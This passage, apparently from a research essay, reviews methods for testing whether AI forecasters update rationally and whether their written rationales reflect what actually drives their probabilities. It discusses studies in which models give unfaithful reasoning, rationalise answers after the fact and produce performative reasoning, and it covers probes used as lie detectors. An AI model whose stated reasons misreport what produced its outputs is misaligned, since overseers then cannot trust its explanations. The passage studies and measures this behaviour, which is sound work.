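where the prior is the earlier probability and the update is the change from it. The slope M is the Martingale Score. For a rational forecaster it should be zero. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

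They applied the test to the reasoning of six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, each with three kinds of instruction. The material included questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. GPT-4o scored the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning, and the update was the change from one step to the next. When the models reasoned alone on the forecasting questions, all 18 combinations of model and instruction had positive slopes, with an average of 0.037, and 15 were statistically significant. When two copies of a model debated each other, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none was significant.

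A slope of 0.037 has a small effect in one step, moving forecasts of 0.20 and 0.80 apart by about 0.02. If the same slope applied for ten steps, the gap between them would grow from 0.60 to 0.86 without any new evidence. Setups with larger slopes, positive or negative, also had worse Brier scores. These models are now old, and He and colleagues did not supply outside evidence during the reasoning, so their results concern how a model's forecasts change as it reasons and are only weak evidence of how they change in response to news.

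A forecaster can update badly and still have a slope of zero. If it adds 0.05 to every forecast after reading anything, the regression's constant term absorbs the drift. Poor calibration can also interfere with the test, because the martingale property averages over what the forecaster expects, whereas the regression averages over what actually happens. If a forecaster gives 0.90 to events that happen 70% of the time, accurate news will tend to pull those forecasts down, even if the forecaster handles each report perfectly.

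### How noise hides entrenchment

Random error in the prior pushes the slope down. If a run happens to give 0.80 when the forecaster's usual answer is 0.70, the next forecast will probably be back near 0.70, and the regression will record a high prior followed by a fall. Let V be the variance of the forecaster's usual answers across questions, E the variance of the random error, and β the slope the experimenter would find without error. If the error is fresh each time, the measured slope is

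M = (βV − E)/(V + E).

Suppose the usual answers have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.10, so V is 0.0625 and E is 0.01. A perfectly rational forecaster then has a measured slope of −0.14. A forecaster with a true slope of 0.10, nearly three times the average that He and colleagues measured, has a measured slope of −0.05 and so appears to abandon its views too readily. The measured slope is positive only when the true slope exceeds E/V, or 0.16.

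The positive slopes that He and colleagues found are therefore probably not a product of such noise, and may underestimate the true slopes. If the error had a standard deviation of just 0.05, a measured slope of 0.037 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.08. Their judge, GPT-4o, also adds error, as its scores correlated at 0.78 with those of DeepSeek V3. But a judge that overestimates confidence at one step may well do the same at the next, and an error that affects both steps equally cancels out of the update. The debate results are harder to interpret because some of the slopes that were not significant were larger than most of the significant ones for solitary reasoning. The estimates must therefore be imprecise, and the experiment does not show that debate eliminates entrenchment.

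An experimenter who controls the news can correct for this by running the forecaster twice before supplying the article, using the first forecast as the prior in the regression and the second as the starting point for measuring the update. An accidentally high first forecast then no longer makes the forecaster appear to lower its estimate. The slope will still be somewhat too close to zero, but noise will not give it the wrong sign on average.

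### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) derives a related test for a series of forecasts of one event. The uncertainty of a forecast p is defined as p(1 − p), and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A forecast that swings back and forth without settling has more movement than its fall in uncertainty justifies.

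The rate-cut forecasts satisfy the rule. The forecast starts at 0.55 and moves to 0.70 with probability 4/7 or to 0.35 with probability 3/7. Expected movement is 4/7 × 0.15² + 3/7 × 0.20² = 0.03. Uncertainty starts at 0.2475 and averages 0.2175 after the news, so it also falls by 0.03 on average.

In the 2019 working version, Augenblick and Rabin apply the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people who changed their forecasts too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on the sports betting exchange Betfair passed the test after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

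Noise in the forecasts increases the measured movement. With an error of 0.10 in each forecast, the expected movement on the inflation news would rise to 0.05, while the fall in uncertainty would stay at 0.03. Movement would then exceed the fall in uncertainty by 67%, even for a forecaster whose judgement was faultless. Augenblick and Rabin reply that errors this large may deserve to count as a failing. That is reasonable for someone who has to act on a single forecast, but less so for an experimenter who wants to know whether the forecaster weighs evidence correctly.

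The finding that people revise their forecasts too much seems to conflict with Tetlock's finding that experts revised theirs too little. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, which could account for both results. A failed prediction is strong evidence against the view behind it, while people who follow an event for months see mostly weak evidence. Tetlock's experts also had a theory to protect, and tournament forecasters had less reason to care how a question was resolved.

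### Writing down the likelihood ratios

If forecasters do not keep to Bayes' rule by themselves, a system could apply it for them. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compares the two approaches. Murphy's main system searches the web and, after each search, has a language model rewrite a summary of the evidence together with a new probability. The update is verbal, in that no formula connects the old number to the new one. In the explicit version, the model only rates the evidence, and arithmetic does the rest:

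new log-odds = starting log-odds + α × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … ).

Each λ is the logarithm of an estimated likelihood ratio for one search result. Asking for that ratio directly gave inflated values that often pointed in the wrong direction. Murphy instead asked, in separate calls, how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each rating has 0.5 added to avoid dividing by zero, so ratings of 8 and 4 give λ = log(8.5/4.5), or 0.64.

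The factor α corrects for counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the model assigns a ratio of 1.9 to the fall in inflation and another 1.9 to a bond rally that only reflects that fall. Counting both would raise the forecast from 0.55 to 0.82. An α of 0.5 would bring it back to 0.70, the result of counting the fall once.

On 80 questions with the same search results, the verbal system did clearly better than the explicit versions. Its Brier score, converted from the index that Murphy uses, was about 0.088, compared with 0.117 for the best explicit version and 0.136 for the starting probabilities alone. The comparison gave the explicit versions an advantage, because Murphy chose α for each using the same 80 questions. The best one had an α of 0.35, and another did best with an α of 0, which ignores the evidence altogether.

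Arithmetic probably did not hold the explicit versions back. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) find that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models calculate the exact answer in an invented protein-classification task with known likelihoods. When they use code, they also come close on versions of the task that have no exact formula. News, however, does not come with known likelihoods, and a rating from 0 to 10 may lose much of what a model can learn from an article.

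Explicit updating also makes no allowance for rethinking evidence already seen. One of Murphy's questions was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the verbal system stayed at 0.65 through several inconclusive searches and then submitted 0.28. It had put together earlier signs that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw by hand, and its last searches had found nothing decisive. The site did not make the change in time, and the other four runs did not make this inference. A strict test would count the drop as a fault, because Bayes' rule assumes a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows. A single unexplained update by a real forecaster may come from further thought, and only a tendency to move in a predictable direction is evidence of bias.

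The explicit method lets a reader see what each fact contributed. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that records a base probability, gives each factor a multiplier for the odds, and computes the forecast mechanically. For the rate cut, it might record a base of 0.55 and a multiplier of 1.9 for inflation, giving 0.70. A reader who doubts the inflation multiplier can remove it and get 0.55 without rerunning anything.

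The record shows how the multipliers produced the forecast, but the agent could still have chosen 1.9 to reach 0.70. An experimenter can ask for the multiplier again in a run that shows neither the base probability nor the other factors. The experimenter can also delete the inflation report from the documents, rerun the whole system, and check whether the new forecast is near the 0.55 that the record implies.

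## What a moved or unmoved forecast proves

Suppose an experimenter deletes an article about falling inflation and the forecast probability of a June rate cut stays at 0.70. This suggests that the forecaster did not use the inflation figure, even though its rationale cites it. In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri defends the principle behind this inference with the example of a juror who seems to believe the defendant is guilty because of an eyewitness's testimony. If we learned that the testimony made no difference to whether she believed this, or how strongly, we would rightly conclude that it was not her reason.

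Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) applied the same principle to language models in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* They inserted mistakes into the written reasoning of Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, and expected its answer to change if the reasoning was faithful.

Deleting an article shows only whether the article changes the forecast when the other documents and the model's existing knowledge stay the same. A fact can be the forecaster's real reason even if deleting the article that reports it leaves the forecast unchanged.

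### Two articles with the same figure

Suppose two articles, A and B, report the same fall in inflation. The forecast is 0.70 with either or both articles and 0.55 with neither. An experimenter who deletes one article at a time will find no effect from either, although the figure they share raises the forecast by 0.15.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members, gives a more sensible answer. The experimenter deletes the articles in every possible order and records how far the forecast drops at each step. Deleting A first leaves the forecast at 0.70, and then deleting B lowers it to 0.55, so A gets 0 and B gets 0.15. The opposite order reverses these amounts, so each article averages 0.075. If three articles contained the figure and any one of them was enough to keep the forecast at 0.70, each would get 0.05.

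These credits always add up to the effect of deleting all the articles. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses this property to divide credit among search methods that find documents for language models, and *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies Shapley values to the documents behind a model's summaries. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* also defines one source as redundant given another if it adds no information beyond the other. Each inflation article is redundant given the other, but deleting both still loses the information.

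Shapley values do not show how the articles work together. Three quite different forecasters would give both articles the same value:

| How the articles combine | Forecast without A | Forecast without B | Forecast without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.075 |
| Each adds something separately | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.55 | 0.075 |
| Neither works without the other | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.075 |

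The articles might move the forecast only together if A reported the inflation figure and B reported that the bank had promised to cut once inflation fell that far. Deleting one article at a time would then credit each with 0.15, for a total of twice their combined effect. Reporting the forecasts themselves alongside the Shapley values is therefore worthwhile.

### The cost of testing combinations

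Eight articles can form 2⁸ = 256 sets. Running each set 50 times takes 12,800 forecasts, compared with 450 for the original set and the eight sets with one article removed.

An experimenter can avoid most of this work by sampling orders at random. Each order of eight articles passes through seven sets of documents between the full set and the empty one, so 20 orders require at most 142 sets, counting those two, or 710 forecasts at five runs each. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the credit for one of the two inflation articles would have a standard error of about 0.02. Much of that error comes from the choice of orders, because each inflation article gets 0 if it is removed before the other and 0.15 if it is removed after. Pairing each order with its reverse removes this part of the error.

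Deleting whole clusters of related articles requires fewer forecasts. If the eight articles fall into three clusters, on inflation, unemployment and retail sales, the experimenter needs only four sets of documents, including the original. If deleting the inflation cluster lowers the forecast to 0.55, the experimenter can restore its articles one at a time to see which are enough to bring the forecast back to 0.70.

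It is hard to decide what belongs in a cluster. If a cluster is too narrow, the same fact remains elsewhere in the evidence. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that facts often appear in several places in long visual documents, and that masking a single region can hide a model's dependence on the fact. Effects may cancel if a cluster is too broad. For example, falling inflation might raise the log-odds of a cut by 0.65, while rapid wage growth lowers them by the same amount. Deleting an article that reports both would then leave the forecast unchanged, even if the forecaster had weighed both facts carefully. Editing each fact separately would reveal the two effects.

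### Other reasons a forecast may not move

A forecaster that knows the inflation figure from training may stay at 0.70 whatever the experimenter deletes from the documents, and its rationale can truthfully cite the figure even after it has been removed. To check for this, the experimenter can give the model the edited documents in a separate run and ask what happened to inflation. If the model knows, telling it to forget is unlikely to help, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found. The experimenter could instead choose a newer figure. Moving the story to an invented country is another option, but the forecaster could then no longer use what it knows about how the real bank behaves.

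Reversing the fact instead of deleting it creates another problem, because a forecaster that has already learned that inflation fell may discount a report that it rose. Suppose it gives the edited figure only a 20% chance of being correct. Its forecast should then be 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.63, a drop of only 0.07. If it fully accepted the edited figure, its forecast would drop by 0.35.

The experimenter can ask the forecaster separately which figure the documents give and which figure it believes. The answers help but are not conclusive. *One Fabrication Is Enough* found that a model can express doubts when asked without those doubts affecting its forecast. A rationale that rejects the edited figure is better evidence of disbelief, because it gives the reason for staying at 0.70.

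The forecaster may also reach the same number through different reasoning. In *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026) had three open models answer arithmetic, reading and exam questions 20 times each, and picked out the most typical line of reasoning for each question. They then showed the model that reasoning and told it not to reuse any of the steps or conclusions. The more capable models kept their accuracy by finding other lines of reasoning, although their reasoning became less faithful by the researchers' measure.

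When a question has one right answer, good arguments of different kinds should converge on it. Two independent arguments about a rate cut are less likely to both lead to exactly 0.70. If replacing falling inflation with poor retail sales in the rationale doesn't change the forecast at all, something else may be determining it, such as a market price in the documents or a habit of answering 0.70. Deleting the market price as well would test the first explanation.

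Sometimes a cited fact affects the forecast only through its consequences. If the forecaster relies on the governor's pleased reaction to the inflation figure, deleting the figure but keeping the reaction may not change the forecast. The probability identity in the previous section also implies that a forecaster that already expected inflation to fall should hardly react when the news is removed.

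### What else can move a forecast

A moved forecast can be just as misleading. If an edit makes the documents contradict each other, the forecast may drop from 0.70 towards 0.50 because the forecaster gives them less weight, not because it used the new figure.

Deleting a fact that counts against a cut can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the documents also report rapid wage growth, which makes a cut less likely. Deleting that report should raise the forecast above 0.70 if the forecaster uses the evidence, but will lower it if the forecaster moves towards 0.50 whenever its documents look incomplete.

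A forecast may also move because of the new text's length or topic, or because the forecaster defers to anything new and confidently stated. For example, Lu and Zhang's forecasters raised their probabilities after reading neutral articles. Placebo edits can measure these effects if they match the real edit closely enough.

An unstable forecaster will also change its forecast after many edits, regardless of their content. Yeo and colleagues found this problem with Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own work. Self-Refine scored well on their test of inserted mistakes, and they link that score to its weak performance on the questions themselves. A method that changes its answers easily will also change them after an inserted mistake, so a high sensitivity score can be a sign of unreliability.

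Even if the fact itself moved the forecast, it may have done so for a reason other than the one in the rationale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Alvin Plantinga, who imagines seeing Sylvia, becoming rattled and spilling hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for believing that it hurts. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

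Bondy and Carter's *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* discusses an example from Ram Neta that is closer to the problem with rationales. Roderick, on his deathbed, thinks his only achievement was solving a famous philosophical problem. Timothy then proves that the solution fails. Roderick believes this failure supports the conclusion that his life was worthless, and he comes to believe that conclusion, but out of despair and not by inference. The failure caused his belief, and he would cite it as a good reason, but he did not believe the conclusion for that reason.

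A forecaster might react to the cheerful tone of an article about falling inflation, then write that lower inflation gives the central bank room to cut rates. Deleting the article would lower the forecast probability of a cut, as the rationale implies, but because of the missing tone rather than the missing inflation figure. Rewriting the article in a gloomy tone with the same figure would test for this.

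An experimenter can also edit the step between the fact and the forecast, for example by adding a statement that the bank will disregard this month's inflation figure because a temporary tax cut distorted it. If the forecaster's stated reason is its real one, the figure should now matter much less, and deleting it might lower the forecast by 0.02 instead of 0.15. If deleting it still lowers the forecast by 0.15, the figure probably affects the forecast through something other than the bank's response to inflation.

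### When a belief is held for a reason

On the simple counterfactual account of causation, one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, give a standard counterexample in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window. Either rock would have been enough to shatter it, so on this account neither throw was a cause. An experimenter makes the same mistake by deleting one of two inflation articles, seeing no change in the forecast, and concluding that the forecaster ignored the deleted article. The remaining article may have been enough to support the same forecast.

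This is the problem of overdetermination, which also affects beliefs. McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, imagines Sally, who has good reasons for a belief but also badly wants it to be true. Either her reasons or her wishful thinking would be enough to sustain the belief. She would still hold it if she lost her reasons, so the simple account implies that they play no part in it. McCain thinks this implication is plainly wrong, and that many ordinary beliefs are probably like Sally's.

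His solution uses James Woodward's theory of causation, which defines causes by what would happen under ideal experimental interventions. To test whether Sally's reasons are an actual cause of her belief, we may first switch off her wishful thinking, as long as she would still hold the belief with her reasons in place. We then remove the reasons, and if the belief disappears, they were a cause.

The same procedure works for the two inflation articles. The experimenter deletes B and confirms that the forecast stays at 0.70, then deletes A with B still missing. The drop to 0.55 shows that A was a cause, and reversing the order of deletion shows the same for B. The forecast must stay at 0.70 after the first deletion, because otherwise an experimenter could keep deleting evidence until almost any article seemed to matter.

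McCain also requires a person's reasons to be strong enough to sustain the belief without its other causes. For the rate-cut forecast, the test is whether it stays near 0.70 when the cited facts remain but other influences, such as the market price, are removed. Those influences may still have contributed to a forecast that passes, but it did not need them.

Turri counts overdetermining causes as causes, but admits in a note to having no clear intuition about whether each of them makes a difference. Turri also suggests that basing may come in degrees or require a minimum contribution. Forecasting tests already use both ideas. Shapley values assign degrees of influence, and Sarfati and colleagues set a minimum threshold of 0.05.

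Deletion tests have more trouble with backup reasons. One forecaster might rely only on inflation but turn to retail sales when the inflation figure is missing. Another might use both from the start, though either would be enough. Both would forecast 0.70 if at least one figure remained and 0.55 if neither did. Marshall Swain's counterfactual theory, which accepts backup reasons, would count retail sales as a reason for both forecasters. Turri objects with the example of a reserve baseball pitcher who sits in the clubhouse while the starting pitcher wins the game. The reserve would have won it too, but he made no difference to this victory. An experimenter who sees only the forecasts cannot tell whether retail sales contributed to the original forecast or were only a backup. The original rationale is some evidence if it is faithful, but the experiment is meant to test whether it is.

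Other philosophers deny that a reason has to cause a belief for the belief to rest on it. In Keith Lehrer's 1971 example of the superstitious lawyer, only tarot cards sustain the lawyer's belief that the client is innocent, but the lawyer also understands and accepts a good argument for it. In Bondy and Carter's simpler version, a lawyer has good evidence of her client's innocence and reasons carefully from it, but brain scientists have made the evidence incapable of affecting her belief. They argue that she has still inferred the client's innocence from the evidence, and that this is enough for her belief to rest on it, though they don't claim that she knows the client is innocent. If they are right, an unmoved forecast may still rest on the evidence it cites.

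Turri thinks such views make it too easy to base a belief on a reason. In one of his examples, Martin judges that he has two good reasons to believe in life elsewhere in the universe: Mars has water beneath its surface, and conditions suitable for life are abundant. But he is exhausted, and believes for only the second reason. If judging a reason good were enough to base a belief on it, this would be impossible, yet it seems ordinary. Similarly, a forecaster could cite inflation and retail sales, and endorse both as good evidence if asked, even though only inflation had affected the forecast.

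Someone who reads a rationale to learn which news should change the forecast needs the stated reasons to be the ones that produced it. The brain scientists' lawyer would not help this reader, because new evidence about her client would not change her mind. But a reader who wants to know whether 0.70 is a sensible forecast can still assess the argument on its merits, because an argument can be good even if it played no part in producing the number.

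### Requiring coherence as well as influence

A forecaster can pass a test that checks only for movement by changing its answer for no good reason. Han, Lee and Do (2026) try to avoid this in *RFEval* by requiring a model's output to be coherent as well as responsive. They tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems in areas including mathematics, code, law and scientific paper review. They began the model's reasoning with a flawed argument, written by OpenAI's o3, for a particular wrong answer, then let the model continue.

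Their criterion for faithful reasoning has two parts:

- **Coherent stance.** The reasoning, any explanation and the final answer must support the same conclusion, or the model must say what was wrong with the earlier step when it departs from it. This applies to the original output and to the output after the insertion.
- **Causal influence.** After the insertion, the conclusion of the model's own reasoning, or its final answer, must differ from the original.

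Han and colleagues scored a case only if the inserted argument supported a different conclusion from the model's original reasoning. If both supported the same conclusion, an unchanged answer would not show whether the model had relied on the inserted argument.

By this criterion, 49.7% of the scored outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest share of faithful outputs, at 73%, and Mistral's Magistral-Small had the lowest, at 26%. Most failures came from incoherence after the insertion. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models often abandoned the inserted argument without identifying its flaw, while the Qwen models more often gave a final answer that did not match their new reasoning.

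The 49.7% does not mean that half of these models' ordinary rationales are false. Incoherence was comparatively rare in the original outputs, and a model that drops an argument someone else put into its reasoning, without saying so, has not necessarily misreported its own reasons. Han and colleagues describe the measure as a behavioural proxy. They also had trouble inserting arguments into closed models, which often treated the text as the user's and not as their own reasoning.

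The criterion also fails models that reject the inserted argument for good reason. Suppose a model points out the argument's flaw and then returns to its original answer. Its output is coherent, but it doesn't meet Han and colleagues' definition of causal influence because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. A forecasting test could instead record an open rejection as a separate result. If the edited documents report that inflation rose, and the forecaster explains in its rationale why that figure is probably a mistake and keeps its forecast at 0.70, it has still responded to the edit.

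Adding a coherence check would still improve most deletion tests. It would catch a forecast that drops to 0.35 when the rationale's case for a cut is as strong as before. It might also clarify some of the 23% of high-impact removals after which Eternis-Forecaster's reasoning did not detectably change, because a judge would compare the direction of the argument with the number instead of counting shared words. To solve the redundancy problem, the experimenter would still have to remove every source of the fact.

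### What each result supports

The table assumes enough runs to separate real movement from noise.

| Result | What it supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one article leaves the forecast at 0.70 | The forecaster did not need that article, given the others | That it ignored the fact in the article |
| Deleting either of two articles changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the forecast to 0.55 | The forecast depends on something the articles share | Which article the forecaster used, or whether it used both |
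| Deleting every report of the fact leaves the forecast at 0.70 | The forecaster did not need the documents to supply the fact | That the fact is irrelevant, since the model may know it, expect it or have a backup reason |
| Reversing the fact everywhere leaves the forecast at 0.70, and the forecaster accepts the new version | The fact's direction had little effect, given the other evidence | That it would have no effect if another sufficient reason were missing |
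| An edit moves the forecast, with no placebo for comparison | Something about the new prompt may have mattered | That the fact mattered |
| Reversing the fact moves the forecast in the expected direction, and further than a matched placebo does | The content of the fact affected the forecast | That it did so for the reason in the rationale |
| The fact loses its effect when the experimenter breaks the link that the rationale describes | The fact worked at least partly through the stated reason | That the rationale includes every important influence, or that the forecast is accurate |

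## Whether the model's internal state settles the question

One model may base its forecast on both falling inflation and poor retail sales, while another uses inflation alone and would use retail sales only if the inflation evidence were removed. The two models can respond identically to every edit, and their rationales may be identical too. But when they read the original documents, the retail figures contribute only to the first model's forecast, so the models must differ internally. This is the best argument for examining a model's internal computation, because that computation produces the forecast, while the rationale and the response to edits are only indirect evidence of how.

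### How a pooling probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A pooling probe combines the lists for a whole stretch of text into one list, and converts that into a probability. The simplest way to combine them is to average. The probe that Sarfati and colleagues used to test rationales takes a weighted average:

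x̄ = Σ aᵢxᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ).

Here xᵢ is the list for token i, and q is a learned list that determines which tokens count most. The probe then computes

z = w·x̄ + b and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where w holds a learned weight for each number and b is a constant. The score z is therefore a log-odds.

To train their probes, Sarfati and colleagues ran Eternis-Forecaster 8B once on each of tens of thousands of questions, and a language model marked each answer right or wrong. Training adjusts q, w and b to make p high for right answers and low for wrong ones, and leaves the forecaster unchanged. The probe therefore estimates the chance that the forecaster's answer is correct. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the probe assigns the right one a higher probability about 75% of the time.

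The forecaster's stated probabilities rank answers about equally well, but they are too high. Answers it rated at about 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. A similar probe was much better calibrated.

### The probe follows the forecast

Sarfati and colleagues compared probe readings before and after the 1,303 article removals and 489 insertions of false articles. The size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the forecast's shift, and the two moved in the same direction in 83.6% of the 1,792 cases. In the 107 removals where the forecast moved but the written reasoning did not detectably change, the probe still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues describe the probe as a lie detector for unfaithful reasoning.

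The probe and the forecast should move together, though, because on these open-ended questions the stated probability is the forecaster's confidence that its answer is right, and the probe was trained to predict whether it is right. An edit that makes the answer look more likely to be right should raise both. Their agreement is good evidence that the shifts were not just errors in writing down the final number, but it doesn't show which fact caused them.

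Chance could also produce some of the agreement. If both readings come from the same three runs, a run whose reasoning happens to end confidently will give both a high stated probability and a high probe reading, whether or not the missing article mattered. Reading the probe at the end of the prompt, before the forecaster writes anything, would avoid this, because the activations there are essentially the same on every run. Probes read at that point rank answers about as well as probes read later. Replacing the article with a neutral one, rather than removing it, would also help, because removal takes the article's tokens out of the text that the probe pools.

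In the 107 silent cases, the probe moved by 0.065 on average, compared with 0.088 in other cases where the forecast moved by nearly the same amount. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model processes the two kinds of case differently. But the difference may arise only because the probe partly reflects the reasoning, which changed less in the silent cases.

Even a perfect version of this test would need the edited prompt, because the evidence of unreported influence is a difference between two readings. A single reading gives only a level of confidence, so someone with one forecast and its rationale cannot use the probe to find out whether the rationale left something out.

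### What else a probe might detect

A probe trained to predict correctness can learn to detect anything correlated with it. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86–94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and 26–33% of the time when they did not, so the probe may partly detect whether the articles support the answer. If it does, removing an article that names the answer would lower the probe's reading even if the forecaster had relied on something else.

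*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that researchers can establish what a probe measures only by testing it on cases where the candidate explanations predict different results. For a forecaster, one such case would be a question where the articles strongly support an answer but the forecaster gives it a low probability because of something it remembers from training. A probe that measures the forecaster's confidence in that answer should give a low value, while one that measures the articles' support for it should give a high value.

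A probe applied late in the reasoning could also be detecting words that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several possible answers. Just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate from the model's activations 97% of the time, while another identified the model's final answer only 22% of the time, barely better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, with a different model and a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to identify than the option about to be named, even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. The experiments differed in too many ways for them to say what reversed the result. A probe on a forecaster needs the same check before anyone treats its reading as a settled judgement.

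### Forecasts made without reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues ran Eternis-Forecaster 32B on each question ten times with its usual reasoning and ten times with an empty chain of thought, so that it had to answer at once. They call the second method forced answering. The forced answer matched the usual one on 67% of the main test questions, but on 64% and 56% of two sets from a different source. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 points on the main test, and the gain was smaller on the other two sets. Average stated confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test.

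The 67% may understate how settled the answers were, because reasoned runs also disagree with one another. For the 8B model, the share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30% as the researchers made its sampling more random. A second batch of reasoned runs would be a fair baseline for the forced answers.

Reasoning mostly made the 32B model more confident in the answer it already favoured, raising the probability of the leading candidate on about two-thirds of questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The right answer was usually not among the candidates, so more reasoning could not supply the information the model lacked.

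One reason for perturbation tests to edit the documents rather than the chain of thought is that the evidence in the prompt may have determined the forecast before the model wrote anything. Changing a written step could then have little effect, even if the forecast depends heavily on the inflation figure and the rationale correctly names it.

Forced answering could also greatly reduce the computation these tests need. A single pass through the model gives the probabilities of its possible forced answers, and these matched the results of repeated sampling almost exactly. Testing eight facts with matched placebos might then take 17 passes instead of 850 full forecasts. But the correlation of 0.90 compares confidence across different questions, so it does not show that the forecaster reacts to an edit in the same way with and without reasoning. If deleting the fall in inflation lowered the forecast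 from 0.70 to 0.55 with reasoning, but only to 0.65 without it, two-thirds of the effect would depend on the reasoning, even though both versions began at 0.70. An experimenter should check a sample of edits both ways before relying on forced answers alone.

Mediation analysis goes further by dividing the effect of a piece of evidence into a direct part and a part that passes through the written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies it to hints planted in questions. To find the direct part for the bank forecast, the experimenter would reverse the inflation figure in the documents but keep the original reasoning. If the forecast fell from 0.70 to 0.60 with the original reasoning, but to 0.35 when the model could write new reasoning, most of the effect would have passed through the text. The paper suggests that a hint that directly reveals the answer encourages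 the model to rationalise it afterwards, while a subtler hint affects the answer more through the reasoning. A market price in the documents may act like the revealing hint, and an inflation figure like the subtler one.

### Easy and hard questions

How much the written reasoning contributes depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off at successive points and tried to predict the final answer with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by asking another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer. They trained their probe to predict the model's own answer, right or wrong, so it comes closer to measuring the model's view than Sarfati and colleagues' probe does.

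On MMLU, which largely tests recall, the probe and forced answering could predict the model's answer long before the text showed it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. In one example, the model wrote that it needed to recall the meaning of "New World Order" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the eventual answer never changed.

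On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became readable from its activations at about the same rate as from its text. GPT-OSS's answer still became readable much later from the text than from the activations, though the gap was smaller than on MMLU. Models reconsidered or backtracked more than twice as often per step in the less confident MMLU responses, which suggests that doing so usually reflected real uncertainty. But the researchers found no consistent relationship between when this happened and shifts in the probe's output.

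In forecasts by Eternis-Forecaster 32B, as in the MMLU results, the answer usually comes early. This may be specific to that model and its short prompts of about five articles. A forecaster that has to combine fifty documents or work out a base rate might depend on its written steps, as DeepSeek-R1 did on the science questions. The two studies are also not independent, since Sarfati and Boppana co-wrote both papers. The company that makes the Eternis forecasters also co-wrote the study of them.

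### Changing activations as well as reading them

A model may contain information that it does not use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show this with probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. They replaced the part of one person's activations along that direction with the corresponding part from someone born in another decade, then checked whether the model's predicted birth decade changed to match. With the probe that fitted the birth years most closely, the mean squared error in the predicted decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the birth years less well but reduced the error to 7.1. An experimenter who chooses the probe with the closest fit can therefore end up testing a direction that the model does not use.

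Sarfati and colleagues' probe reads a direction that predicts correctness, and directions of this kind have a poor record in such tests. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of pushing a model along a correctness direction, and none consistently changed its success on new questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that pushing along a refusal direction had a strong effect, but pushing along a correctness direction had no comparable effect. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a direction that predicted whether errors would spread through the reasoning had no more effect than random directions.

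Stated confidence is a more promising target. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that changing activations just after a model's answer raised or lowered the confidence it then stated. This suggests that the model stores a level of confidence before stating it. When a model makes a forecast, that level may largely determine the probability it gives, but an experimenter would still have to find out which evidence produced that level.

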